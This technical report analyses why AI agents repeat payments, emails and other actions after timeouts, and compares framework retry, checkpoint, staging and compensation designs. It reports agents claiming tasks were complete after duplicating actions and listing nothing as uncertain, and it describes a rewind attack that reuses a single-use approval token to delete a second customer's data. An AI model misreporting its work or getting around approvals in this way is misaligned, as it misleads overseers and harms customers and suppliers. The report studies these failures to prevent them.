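It isn't enough for the check to find that something exists. In one of the tasks that Mansoor and colleagues used, the agent fills in a row for an invoice, and a partial failure can leave a row without an amount. A check for the row alone would return true, and the agent would leave the work half done. Their check instead requires all of

row exists, row's invoice number = 17, row's amount = $240.

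A loose check could also match last month's $240 payment to the same supplier, so invoice 17 would go unpaid. A check that accepts only settled payments is too strict. It returns false for a payment that the bank is still processing, so the wrapper pays again.

A check that correctly returns "false" can still mislead if the service paid only part of a batch. The wrapper should check each invoice separately and resend only the unpaid ones. Nobody can derive such checks from the tool call alone, so a developer who knows the task has to write them.

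### The experiment

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In the customer task, the agent creates and activates a customer record and sends one welcome message. In the invoice task, it updates a row and creates a matching record. They ran each method 25 times per task at each of three fault levels. At the highest level, there was a 35% chance of a timeout after the request had gone out and a 25% chance of a delay before a change became visible.

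| Task | Fault level | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

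The reductions at the high fault level are much too large to be due to chance. On the customer task, the reductions at the two lower levels narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

But the baseline was weak because the researchers told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys, whereas the wrapper added both checks and keys. The table therefore doesn't show how much checking contributes by itself, or how an agent would do without such instructions. In Li's trials, the stronger models usually checked before retrying, although nobody had told them to check.

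A run can count as a success even if the agent duplicated an action. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent completed the customer task in every run but duplicated an action in a fifth of them. The task's published success condition covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages, so a run that sent a second message would still pass.

In a separate run, on the customer task at the medium fault level, the researchers tried checking without retrying:

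| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the action is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying, by eight points, but Mansoor and colleagues don't give the number of runs. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the check and that every retry is another chance for something to go wrong. In each row the two rates add up to 100%, which suggests that a duplicate counted as a failure and that almost nothing else went wrong. The simulated timeouts came after the request had gone out, so few actions were left for a retry to complete. On a network that loses requests, an agent that never retries would leave more invoices unpaid.

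### When the read-back is out of date

Many services answer searches from a copy that lags behind their main records. According to Stripe's *Search*, developers should not search for a charge immediately after making it, because new data normally takes up to a minute to appear. The delay can reach an hour during outages, according to Stripe's *Search charges*. Payments are also most likely to time out during outages, so this kind of search is least reliable when an agent most needs it. Stripe's operations for listing records don't have this delay, so an agent should use those instead.

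An agent can't always make the query that would reliably show whether its request succeeded. Chargebee's *Read consistency* describes a billing service in which fetching a single record by its identifier always returns the current state, but lists may omit recent changes. A new record's identifier typically arrives in the reply, which the agent never received. Unless the agent chose the identifier itself, it has to search a list.

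Li measured the effect of lag in trials where the acknowledgement was lost and the agent read back before retrying. The agent acted twice in 13.4% of the trials with a lagging read path and 0.8% of those with a current one.

The stronger models duplicated fewer writes when they had no read-back than when they had an unreliable one. Across all faults in which the original request took effect, including late commits, they duplicated 31% of non-idempotent writes with a lagging read path, 28% with a current one and 13% with none. When they couldn't check, they asked a simulated human operator in 87% of trials. Posting to a particular social platform was the only operation in the sandbox without a read-back, so the low figure may partly reflect that task. Still, it fits the idea that an empty search gives an agent false confidence.

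### Why checking cannot be enough

Even an up-to-date read-back can't show a payment that hasn't happened yet. The two timelines below start at the timeout. In the first, the network lost the original request, and in the second, the request is in a queue at the bank.

| | 0 s | 10 s | 15 s | 90 s | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost | Timeout | Read-back finds nothing | Agent pays again | Nothing happens | 1 |
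| Request delayed | Timeout | Read-back finds nothing | Agent pays again | Original request goes through | 2 |

The agent did the same thing in both cases because it had the same information. Li proves that a better policy can't avoid this when a write is not idempotent and doesn't accept an idempotency key. Let δ be the time from the timeout until a delayed request takes effect, and λ the lag before a read-back shows it. Suppose an agent that acts only on what it observes always gets the invoice paid within time T if the original request was lost. If the request was instead delayed with δ > T + λ, the agent always pays twice.

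The proof takes four steps:

1. If the request was lost, only a second request can pay the invoice. The policy must therefore send one at some time r, no later than T.
2. If the request was delayed, no read-back shows the payment before δ + λ. Until then, every observation is the same as if the request had been lost.
3. Since r ≤ T < δ + λ, the policy has the same observations up to time r in both cases. It therefore sends a second request in the delayed case too.
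4. The original request takes effect at δ, and the supplier has now received two payments.

The argument holds even with no lag (λ = 0), and it also applies to policies that make random choices. If a policy has a 90% chance of paying an invoice within T when the first request is lost, it sends a second request just as often when the first is only delayed, and so pays twice at least 90% of the time in that case.

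The proof does not apply if an idempotency key makes the second request harmless. It also does not apply if a status query can distinguish a request still in progress from one that has ended without effect, because the two timelines then no longer look alike. Liu and colleagues include such a query in their simulator. The only other way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to limit δ.

### How long to wait

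Suppose the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a time Δ after the timeout or not at all. If the payment happens, it happens within Δ of the timeout and becomes visible within Δ + λ. If the agent waits that long and the read-back finds nothing, the original request can no longer take effect and a retry is safe. With a two-minute limit on processing and a list that lags by up to a minute, the agent checks after three minutes. If the retry also times out, the agent starts the wait again.

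Agents tend to leave out Δ. In Li's trials with late commits, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still acted twice. Nearly all had waited for the documented lag, starting when they received the error. Suppose an email goes out 90 seconds after the request and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder, so it appears at 210 seconds. An agent that receives a timeout at 30 seconds and waits 120 seconds before checking will look at 150 seconds, find nothing and send a second email.

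TCP waits for the same reason before reusing sequence numbers, so that old segments carrying them are gone. Its two-minute segment lifetime covers only time spent in the network, whereas Δ must also cover time in queues inside the service and any bank behind it. An agent that relies on read-backs also has to wait before every retry, while TCP can resend an unacknowledged segment without this wait because the receiver can detect duplicates.

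Few services document such a limit, as Li points out, and without one any waiting time is a guess. Some payment networks build one in. On the blockchain Solana, each transaction includes the hash of a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once that hash is too old. Solana's *Transaction Confirmation & Expiration* gives the example of a rejection at 152 blocks. Solana tells developers to check that the first transaction's hash has expired before they sign a replacement. As the receiver, Solana enforces the limit, whereas TCP only assumes one. The validity period in an x402 authorisation can serve the same purpose.

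Checking too often can overload a system and worsen delays, even when each check is harmless on its own. In April 2025, India's instant payment network, UPI, suffered a large outage. According to The Free Press Journal's *UPI Status Check Rules Tightened, NPCI Moves To Prevent Repeat Outages*, banks that had received no response kept sending status checks, which overloaded the system. IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage* reports that the network's operator then told banks to wait 90 seconds before the first check and to make at most three, preferably within two hours.

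### What an empty read-back is worth

The proof shows that any checking policy fails if the delay is long enough, but it doesn't show how common such delays are. Suppose that in 1,000 hypothetical timeouts, the network lost the request in 500, the bank made the payment but the reply was lost in 450, and the payment is still in progress in 50. An agent that retries without checking pays twice in half of these cases. If it first does a current read-back, it finds the 450 completed payments and retries the other 550, paying twice in 50 of those retries, or 9%. If the read-back also misses a tenth of the completed payments, the agent pays twice in 95 of 595 retries, or 16%.

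If a double payment costs $60 to recover and a late one costs $20, as assumed earlier, retrying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a duplicate is below 25%. At 9%, the agent should therefore retry after an empty read-back, even though this isn't strictly safe. For an email to every customer, a 9% chance of a duplicate may be far too high.

Models don't seem to weigh this risk consistently. Liu and colleagues gave two models a timeout followed by "not found", without telling them that the lookup might be out of date. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 93% of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%. Both chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed, although the order of the options doesn't affect the risk. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions of a supporting test. Yet in Li's longer trials, where the agent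 could keep acting, a model with the same name duplicated most late commits.

### Asking a person or leaving it open

If the agent has no key and no time limit to wait out, it can hand the question to a person. This takes staff time and delays the task. It helps only if the person can find out more than the agent can, for example by phoning the bank, because the payment list alone doesn't show which of the two timelines occurred.

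Li's simulated operator is close to ideal because it has access to the true outcome of every write that returned an error and answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. The action was done exactly once in 99% of the 84 trials where the commit was late and the agent never resent the request.

A safety measure can make agents less likely to ask the operator. Li also tested a guard, a layer of software that reads back before any identical retry and tells the model that it will do so. With late commits, adding the guard reduced the share of trials in which gpt-6-sol asked the operator from 12% to 3% and raised the share in which it checked and then retried from 59% to 88%. The guard's read-back couldn't detect a request in progress either, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests that such a layer should tell the model the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

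The agent can also finish its other work and report the payment as uncertain. This takes no time at first, but the supplier may remain unpaid until someone follows up. This approach also depends on the agent reporting accurately. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 trials in which they had duplicated an action. In 80%, they also listed nothing as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to investigate.

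### Acting only when every possibility is safe

Zhu and colleagues combine these options in one procedure. Their controller starts with a finite list of possibilities, each covering what may have happened, when each pending request would take effect, and how any later attempts would turn out. After every action, it removes the possibilities that conflict with the response. It may take an action only if the action would cause no new violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any remaining possibility, however unlikely.

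The waiting rule follows from the general one. Suppose the list for invoice 17 has three possibilities: the request was lost, the bank paid but the reply was lost, or the bank will pay 60 seconds after the timeout. A current read-back at 10 seconds finds no payment, which rules out the second. The controller still can't pay, because the bank might pay later and create a duplicate. It can pay an unrelated invoice while it waits, then read back again after the 60 seconds have passed. If it still finds no payment, only the first possibility is left and it can safely pay.

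The controller reports completion only if the goal is met under every remaining entry and will stay met after all pending requests take effect. When several actions are allowed, a planner looks up to six decisions ahead. It ranks the actions first by their chance of leading to a completion the controller can certify, then by partial progress and cost.

The researchers tested the planner on 37 simulated cases based on 20 scenarios. It completed 28, but so did three simpler methods that used the same safety check, including one that followed fixed rules for checking and waiting. The planner spent slightly less in simulated fees, 188 units against 191 to 195, but took about 9.5 seconds of computing in total, while the others took less than 0.15. Looking ahead therefore had almost no advantage over following sensible rules. The shared safety check was meant to prevent new violations, and no method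 caused one. Three of the nine unfinished cases offered no way to query the outcome, and every method left them unresolved, although the action had taken effect in one of them.

In a second experiment, two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed actions in 29 of the cases, and the safety check blocked any unsafe proposal. The models completed 30 of 58 runs when the prompt included the planner's recommended next step, and 9 of 58 when they had only the evidence. With the recommendation, unsafe proposals fell from 317 to 123, and false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76. Four of the runs with the recommendation ended in a handoff to a person, which didn't count as completion.

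Advice from the simple rules might have worked just as well, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it. On their own, those rules must have completed at least 20 of the same 29 cases (69%), compared with 52% for the advised models. The comparison is uneven because the models could make only eight proposals per run, but it suggests that ordinary software should choose the recovery steps where it can.

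The main obstacle to using this controller with a real bank is that it needs a list of every possible delay and future response in advance, which is far more than services normally publish. If the true delay isn't on the list, the controller can approve a payment that turns out to be a duplicate. It detects the mistake only if a response contradicts every entry, and then it stops. If a bank sets no limit on processing time, an accurate list always includes the possibility that the first payment will still go through, so a read-back that shows no payment never makes it safe to send a second request without a key.

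## What agent frameworks record, replay, hold back and undo

A framework can check on a payment only if it still has a record of sending the request. It may also resend the request automatically before the model receives an error, and it is rarely the only software that does so.

### How retries multiply

Between the model's decision and the bank, one tool call can pass through five layers that each retry:

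- the HTTP client, which sends the request;
- the payment company's software library, which calls the HTTP client;
- the agent framework, which runs the call as a step and can repeat the step;
- a workflow engine, which restarts a task that has failed;
- the model, which can issue the call again after an error.

When every attempt by the layers below fails, a layer counts that as one failed attempt of its own. If the layers allow a₁, a₂, …, aₙ attempts, the bank can receive up to a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ requests for one payment. Three layers with three attempts each allow up to 27 requests, and five such layers allow up to 243.

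Random losses almost never trigger all 27 attempts, but a fault that blocks every reply does, because every attempt appears to fail and the layers keep retrying.

A time limit in an outer layer reduces the number of requests but does not remove the problem. Suppose the library waits 30 seconds for each reply and the framework allows 60 seconds for the whole step. The framework then cancels the step before the library's third attempt, which leaves at most 18 requests. If a request has already reached the bank, the payment may still go through after the framework cancels the step.

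If the bank recognises idempotency keys, the number of payments depends on which layer creates the key. The table assumes that the library, the framework and the workflow engine each make three attempts.

| The software creates a new key for | Keys | Most payments the bank can make |
|---|---|---|
| Each HTTP request | 27 | 27 |
| Each call to the library | 9 | 9 |
| Each start of the task | 3 | 3 |
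| The payment, once, before the task first starts | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the library correctly reuses its key for its own retries, and the supplier may still receive nine payments.

### What frameworks do by default

LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, divides an agent into steps called nodes. In a typical agent, one node calls the model and another runs the tool calls that the model returns. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, a node that exceeds its time limit raises an error that the default retry policy treats as retryable. LangGraph retries a node only if a developer has attached a retry policy. The defaults LangChain listed in June 2026 were three attempts in total and a half-second wait before the first retry.

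LangChain deliberately made its node timeout retryable. The default policy does not retry Python's built-in timeout error, so LangChain defined the node timeout as a separate type of error. The JavaScript version does the same, according to LangChain's *NodeTimeoutError*. A TinyFish newsletter reports that the change came with a warning telling developers whose nodes have non-idempotent side effects to opt out before upgrading.

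*Fault Tolerance in LangGraph* (Long and Runkle, 2026) explains this default by describing a timeout as a special case of a transient failure, the kind that will probably go away if the software tries again in a moment. That is reasonable for a call to a language model, where a repeat costs some money and changes nothing else. But the same default also covers payments, for which it is wrong.

LlamaIndex, another framework, also doesn't retry unless a developer adds a retry policy. Its *Error handling* describes errors after which a step "can be safely retried", such as an HTTP request timing out because of network congestion. The example doesn't distinguish a request that reads data from one that moves money.

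The default policies for HTTP errors have similar problems. LangGraph's policy retries after any status of 500 or above, although a service can return 500 after completing a write. According to LangChain's documentation, the default policy in JavaScript retries most statuses but not 409, even though a client that gets a 409 from Stripe should retry later with the same key.

A retry in LangGraph runs the whole node again from the beginning. Suppose a node appends a line to the payments file and then pays the invoice. If the payment times out, the retry appends a second line. LangGraph discards the failed attempt's changes to the agent's own state, but it cannot remove the line that attempt added to the file.

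### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

LangGraph saves checkpoints only between steps. If the process crashes after the bank has paid but before the step ends, the last checkpoint was saved before the payment. The framework restores that state and runs the step again.

This can happen without a crash. LangGraph can pause a node to wait for a person, and when the person answers, it runs the node again from the start. If a node emails a supplier that payment is on its way and then asks a manager to approve the payment, the manager's approval restarts the node and the supplier gets a second email. Putting the email in a separate node avoids this.

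The checkpoint's position also determines whether the second request copies the first. If the framework saved a checkpoint after the model's reply and before the tool call, the rerun uses the stored reply and sends the same amount to the same supplier. If the checkpoint is older than the reply, the model has to generate a new reply, which may word the request differently.

Restoring an agent can also bring back permissions it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to delete one customer's data. A manager approves, the agent receives a single-use token, and it deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it, so the employee can direct it to delete another customer's data. When the researchers tried this against a server that checked only the token's signature,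 both attempts succeeded. A server that kept a list of used tokens refused them. Two attempts are few, but the result follows from how the first server works, because using a token doesn't change its signature.

The same thing can happen on the service's side. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that a single-use token reappeared in Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets, after someone restored the database from a snapshot. A payment service that restored an old backup could lose its recent idempotency keys, and would then pay again if a client retried with one of them.

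### Complaints about twelve frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also found at least 45 reports of such problems from users of 12 frameworks. They conclude that none of the frameworks guarantees that it will execute each tool call exactly once. The table lists some of these reports.

| Framework | Reported problem |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Tools run again when the agent resumes |
| CrewAI | The whole group of agents runs twice and resends emails |
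| Claude Code | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
| Google ADK | A rewind leaves external systems as they were |
| n8n | Retries charge customers repeatedly |
| OpenClaw | A replayed incoming message triggers duplicate processing |
| Cursor | Undoing one agent's work reverts the work of others |
| LiveKit | Tools run twice when the agent starts its answer early |

One report proposes that LangGraph wait to rerun an interrupted node until the agent has answers to all of the node's questions. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem there and said it was hard to fix in the current design. Google's ADK documentation warns that rewinding can't undo external effects.

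The survey shows that duplicate execution is a familiar complaint, but it can't show how common the problem is, because popular frameworks attract more reports and nobody counted the runs that went well. The reports also have different causes. The one cited for LiveKit is about duplicate requests to the model, which double the bill for tokens, and the one for Cursor is about undoing too much. Few of the problems in the table begin with a timeout, but the table does show that an agent can repeat an action even when no layer has initiated a retry.

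Another of the survey's sources is a blog post in which Diagrid, a company that sells workflow software, criticizes LangGraph, CrewAI and Google ADK for lacking protection against duplicates. Diagrid has a commercial interest in that criticism, but LangChain's own documentation also says that retries do not make external effects happen exactly once.

### Durable execution, step by step

Durable execution narrows the gap by recording each step as it finishes, so that a restarted program can reuse the results. Take a program that handles invoice 17 in four steps:

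1. It reads the invoice and gets the amount, $240.
2. It creates an idempotency key.
3. It pays the supplier and gets a payment reference.
4. It writes the reference to a file named after the invoice.

The workflow engine stores the result of each step before the program moves on. Suppose the computer fails during step 4. The engine starts the program again from the first line, perhaps on another computer. When the program reaches step 1, the engine finds the stored result and returns $240 without reading the invoice again. It also returns the stored key and payment reference, so the bank receives no second payment request. Step 4 has no stored result, so the engine runs it.

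This works only if the program takes the same path each time. Anything that could vary, such as the time, a random number or a model's reply, has to be a recorded step. If the engine records each reply from an agent's model, a replay produces the same tool calls without querying the model again. TinyFish says Temporal, a workflow engine, works this way with OpenAI's Agents SDK.

Zheng and colleagues argue that durable execution assumes a program that repeats itself exactly, and that language models break this assumption. The objection is weaker when the engine records the model's replies, because a replay then reuses them instead of calling the model again. It still applies when someone rewinds the agent to an earlier point to get a new reply from the model.

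### The moment between paying and recording

Durable execution can't fully protect step 3, because it has the same gap as a payment tool that relies on a bank. If a crash leaves the engine without a result for step 3, the payment may or may not have happened.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, part of its documentation for durable functions, describes two settings for what the engine does in that case. Both use a START record, which shows that a step has begun.

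With the default setting, at-least-once, the software sends the START record and runs the step without waiting for confirmation. If a crash interrupts the step, the replay runs it again. With at-most-once, the software waits until the START record is stored before it runs the step. If it finds that record without a result during replay, it raises an error to report that the step was interrupted, instead of running it again. The table shows both settings applied to step 3, assuming that automatic retries are off and the bank doesn't recognise repeats.

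| The computer crashes | At-least-once | At-most-once |
|---|---|---|
| After START is stored, before the request leaves | Pays once, on the replay | Doesn't pay, reports an interruption |
| After the bank pays, before the result is stored | Pays twice | Pays once, reports an interruption |
| After the result is stored | Pays once | Pays once |

The first two rows of the last column end with the same error, although the supplier has received nothing in one case and $240 in the other. At-most-once execution therefore prevents a double payment but leaves the program to handle an error that doesn't show whether the supplier was paid. It also makes every step wait for a write to storage before starting.

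AWS recommends at-least-once for steps that are safe to repeat and at-most-once for card charges and text messages. It warns that at-most-once covers only a single attempt, so a developer who wants the step to run no more than once must also turn off retries. Together, the two settings guarantee at most one payment. AWS says in its documentation that they guarantee the step runs exactly once, but a crash in the first row leaves the supplier unpaid.

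The default setting is also safe for payments if the request carries an idempotency key that the bank accepts and that survives the crash. AWS tells developers to generate the key inside a step, and LangChain tells them not to generate it inside the node that makes the payment. Both are advising that a separate step create the key and that the software store it before the payment step begins. If the program crashes before storing the key, it creates another, which is harmless because no request has used the first.

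AWS adds that a duplicate-request error on a retry usually means the first attempt succeeded, so the program should treat the error as success. This is risky as a general rule because the first request may still fail, as it can after a 409 from Stripe.

For actions that have no key, LangChain suggests moving them out of nodes that retry, for example into an error handler that runs after the retries have failed. This keeps automatic retries from repeating the action, but a crash can still cause a repeat. Long and Runkle explain that if the process crashes while an error handler is running, LangGraph schedules the handler again when the run resumes.

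### An older name for the problem

Zheng and colleagues point out that this is a case of the output commit problem, which researchers on crash recovery have studied since the 1980s. In rollback recovery, communicating processes save their states from time to time. After a failure, they return to a set of saved states that fit together. A printer or a bank outside the group can't be rolled back with them, so the processes must hold back any output until they can guarantee that they will never return to a state from before they decided to send it.

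An agent meets this requirement if its framework stores the decision to pay, together with the key, before sending the request. The framework in the double transfer to Bob did not, because it could still return to a state from before the agent decided on the transfer. The stored decision lets a restarted agent at least detect that it may have paid. A small amount of memory that survives a crash makes a great difference here, as the single bit does in network protocols. But the record shows only what the agent tried to do, so the agent must still check with the bank whether the payment happened.

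*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a framework built around this distinction. The framework stores the intended action before sending a request, then stores the outcome. If a crash leaves a sent request without a stored outcome, the framework marks the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request on restarting. It may ask the service for a receipt if the tool supports this, and otherwise it can flag the task for attention.

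### Holding effects back until the task is finished

Another approach, which engineers call staging, is to hold every email and payment until the agent has finished the task. Until then, the framework can retry and rewind the work freely because nothing has been sent.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort tool calls by how far the framework can delay or undo them:

- Atomix holds back local file writes and applies them at the end.
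- It carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel reservation, at once and keeps an undo action ready.
- It holds emails, transfers and other irreversible actions, and tells the agent that they are in a queue.

When all the agent's calls have returned, Atomix closes the list of what the task has read and changed. It then waits until no earlier work on the same files or records can still arrive, checks that nothing the agent read has changed since, and releases the held actions. If the task fails, Atomix discards the held actions and runs the undo actions in reverse order.

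One test used a workflow that had to abandon an email after a failure. In 500 trials covering five kinds of failure, Atomix sent none of these emails. A method that acted immediately and tried to undo its actions later sent 400, and one that returned to a checkpoint and replayed from there sent 200. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix was not simply blocking every email. Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

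The result depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

Atomix stood out less on complete tasks. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop, and each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, far more than an agent would normally meet. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Six other methods finished between 0% and 7%, but replaying from a checkpoint finished 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. Staging has an advantage for actions that can't be undone, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer it to a simple replay for recovery alone.

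*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses staging mainly for security. It gives the agent a private copy of its files to change and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks the changes and the outbox together, then releases or discards them. In 45 workflows built to go wrong, for instance by leaking a password or deleting many files, Cordon stopped the harmful action every time, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The tests measure whether the system blocks actions that should never happen, and none involves a payment that should happen once.

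Cordon undid file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences because Git ignores files it hasn't been told to track. The agent could not continue correctly in any of those trials. Adding Git's clean-up command let it continue correctly in 12 of 15.

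### What staging leaves open

A staged payment can still time out. When the framework releases the $240 payment, the network can lose the reply. The framework then can't determine whether the payment went through, which is the same problem an agent would have if it had paid immediately. Staging prevents payments for abandoned tasks, but it doesn't ensure that a wanted payment happens exactly once.

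Holding a request back helps with retries because the framework stores the finished request and can resend an exact copy under the same key without involving the model. Cordon gives each item in its outbox a key and a status. After a crash, it keeps unsent items waiting. If an item may already have been sent, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it leaves the item for someone to review or compensate for.

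Mohammadi and colleagues crashed their prototype 50 times at each of four points around a write to a local database and found no duplicates. In the 100 trials where the crash came before the write, the write never happened. They do not claim exactly-once behaviour for a system spread over several computers.

A task with two irreversible actions can be left half finished. Suppose the agent has to transfer $240 to the supplier and email the customer that the order is paid. Atomix releases the actions one after the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix can't undo the first, so it stops and records which action went out. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no framework can solve this from outside, because the bank and the mail server would have to coordinate the two actions, and ordinary services have no means of doing that.

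### Undoing effects afterwards

Compensation lets actions take effect immediately and reverses them if the task fails. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method in 1987 and called it sagas. A saga divides a long task into short transactions and pairs each with a second action that undoes it. If a trip needs a flight, a hotel and a car, and no car is available, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight.

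An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write the undo actions in advance. SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), has a language model plan the whole task first and turn the plan into a program that pairs every action with one that undoes it. The program adds each completed action to a stack and, after a failure, undoes them in reverse order.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each tool call as the agent makes it, but does no planning. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool, and finally undoes everything in the log in reverse order. It reports what it has done to the agent, so the agent can continue from there. The developer can specify which tool undoes which, or the tool's description can name its counterpart. Otherwise,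 RAC relies on a model's guess.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the methods on three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. Each figure is the number of successes out of three runs.

| Failure | LangGraph | LangGraph told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine stops for a while | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine stops for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
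| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

RAC did best, but three runs are very few, and with the stronger model, GPT-5.4, none of the four methods succeeded at the third task. That task is the only one that requires the agent to reverse completed actions. It needs two cancellations, and the results list 15 for RAC. SagaLLM's published code didn't run for Perera and colleagues, so its figures come from a version they repaired. When they removed SagaLLM's limits on the second task, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary reversals.

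### Compensating for a payment that may not have happened

These tests used failures that the agent could recognise, but a lost acknowledgement is harder for a saga to handle. After a payment times out, RAC may retry it and try another payment tool, and each of those attempts can pay the supplier again. If RAC then rolls back, its published procedure marks the timed-out payment as failed and reverses only completed actions, so it may leave the payment in place. Even if it tried to refund the payment, it would normally get the payment reference from the bank's reply, which never arrived.

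Long and Runkle's flight-booking example is meant to reverse the failed step as well as the completed ones, because that step's outcome is unknown, but their code doesn't do this. When the payment step fails, the program adds "FAILED:process_payment" to a list, but the clean-up step looks for "process_payment" and doesn't find it. The program then releases the seat without requesting a refund, even if the customer has paid.

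Refunding every doubtful payment isn't safe either. If the payment commits late, the refund request can arrive before it. The bank finds nothing to refund, the payment then goes through, and the agent reports that it has reversed everything. LangChain therefore advises asking the service for the status of an operation before compensating for it. As with any read-back, an empty result is weak evidence that the payment won't go through if it could still be in progress.

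The refund can also time out. Retrying it is harmless if it is for a specific charge that the service will refund only once. If the supplier returns the money by ordinary transfer, a retry may send it twice.

### An email, a card charge and a file write

| Action | Can the framework hold it back? | Can it undo it? | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes, if the task doesn't depend on a reply | No, it can only send a correction | The Sent folder may show the email, perhaps late |
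| Card charge | Yes, if no later step needs the result | By a refund, once the charge has gone through | A key makes a retry safe, if the service accepts one |
| File write | Yes, in a private copy | Yes, by restoring the old contents | The framework can read the file |

The file is the easiest case because the framework can control the file system, but restoring the old contents is safe only if nobody else has changed the file since. If a bookkeeper has corrected invoice 16, restoring the file erases the correction. If another program has already read the agent's line and sent the supplier a receipt, restoring the file does not recall the receipt.

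Many payment companies let the agent ask the bank to reserve $240 on the card without taking the money. The agent collects the money once the rest of the task has succeeded, or cancels the reservation if the task fails. A duplicate reservation temporarily ties up some of the customer's credit, which is much less serious than a second charge. The request to collect the money can still time out, but it applies to one specific reservation, so the service can refuse to collect the same one twice.

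Email suits staging because the agent usually needs only confirmation that the message is queued. Compensation is almost useless for email. When RAC finds no undo action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, even if the tool emails every customer. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error would block harmless calls that also have no undo action, such as printing text to the screen.

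Some actions can't be held back or undone. If the agent has to agree a delivery date with the supplier, it can't hold its email until the task is finished, because it needs the supplier's answer to finish. An agent bidding in an auction can't wait either, and a winning bid may be binding. The same problem arises when the agent has to disclose confidential information to get an answer, and when it uses tools whose effects the framework can't observe. Cordon blocks such tools or records that it can't undo their effects.

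## How often agents duplicate actions, and which remedies help

Whether an action happens twice depends on the model that decides to retry, the framework that carries out the call and the service that receives it. Different people control each one, and they disagree about who should prevent duplicates.

### Three views

One view is that double payments are mistakes of weak models, and that more capable models will stop making them. A capable model can read a tool's documentation, check whether the first payment went through, and ask a person if the evidence is unclear. It can do this with thousands of services whose owners have never thought about agents, without anyone having to build anything new.

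Another view is that the framework should prevent duplicate actions, because it keeps records that a model can lose and applies the same rule every time. The framework's team can then protect every tool that its users connect. *Agent-First Tool API* argues for making idempotency "a framework-level guarantee rather than an opt-in tool feature". In one method that AWS describes, the software looks up the action's key in its own store of finished operations before acting.

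Others hold that only the tool contract can prevent duplicates. A tool contract is what a service guarantees about a tool: whether it accepts idempotency keys, whether callers can look up earlier actions, and how soon effects become visible. The model and the framework are on the caller's side of the network, so when a reply is lost, neither can determine whether the action happened. The service has a record of what it did, and only the service can refuse to repeat an action.

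### How LIMBO compares them

Li designed LIMBO to vary the model, the framework and the tool contract separately. Agents do twelve kinds of office task, such as announcing a software release on two social platforms, billing several customers, or refunding a duplicate charge but not the original. Each instruction ends by asking that every action happen exactly once. The agent can also wait, ask the simulated operator for help, and list uncertain operations in its final report.

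In each faulty trial, the sandbox attaches one fault to one chosen write, so every model gets the same fault at the same point. Seven of the twelve faults produce a timeout or a server error that doesn't show the write's outcome. An eighth, redelivery, produces an ordinary confirmation that doesn't show it either. In the other four, which are a temporary refusal, a rate limit, a long outage and a renamed field, the error makes clear that the service has done nothing.

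A trial is an exactly-once success if every required effect is in place at the end, no unrelated record was damaged, and no action took effect more times than the task required. A program grades each trial from the ledger, without relying on a model's judgment. Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models, using a simple agent loop and three production frameworks: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

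### Where strong models succeed and fail

Li classes six of the nine models as frontier models, the most capable of their time, and two as weaker. The ninth, the older gpt-4.1, completed only 87% of its trials, so Li reports it separately. The table shows how often each group duplicated the write with the fault.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
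| Server error after the write succeeded | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | about 70% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

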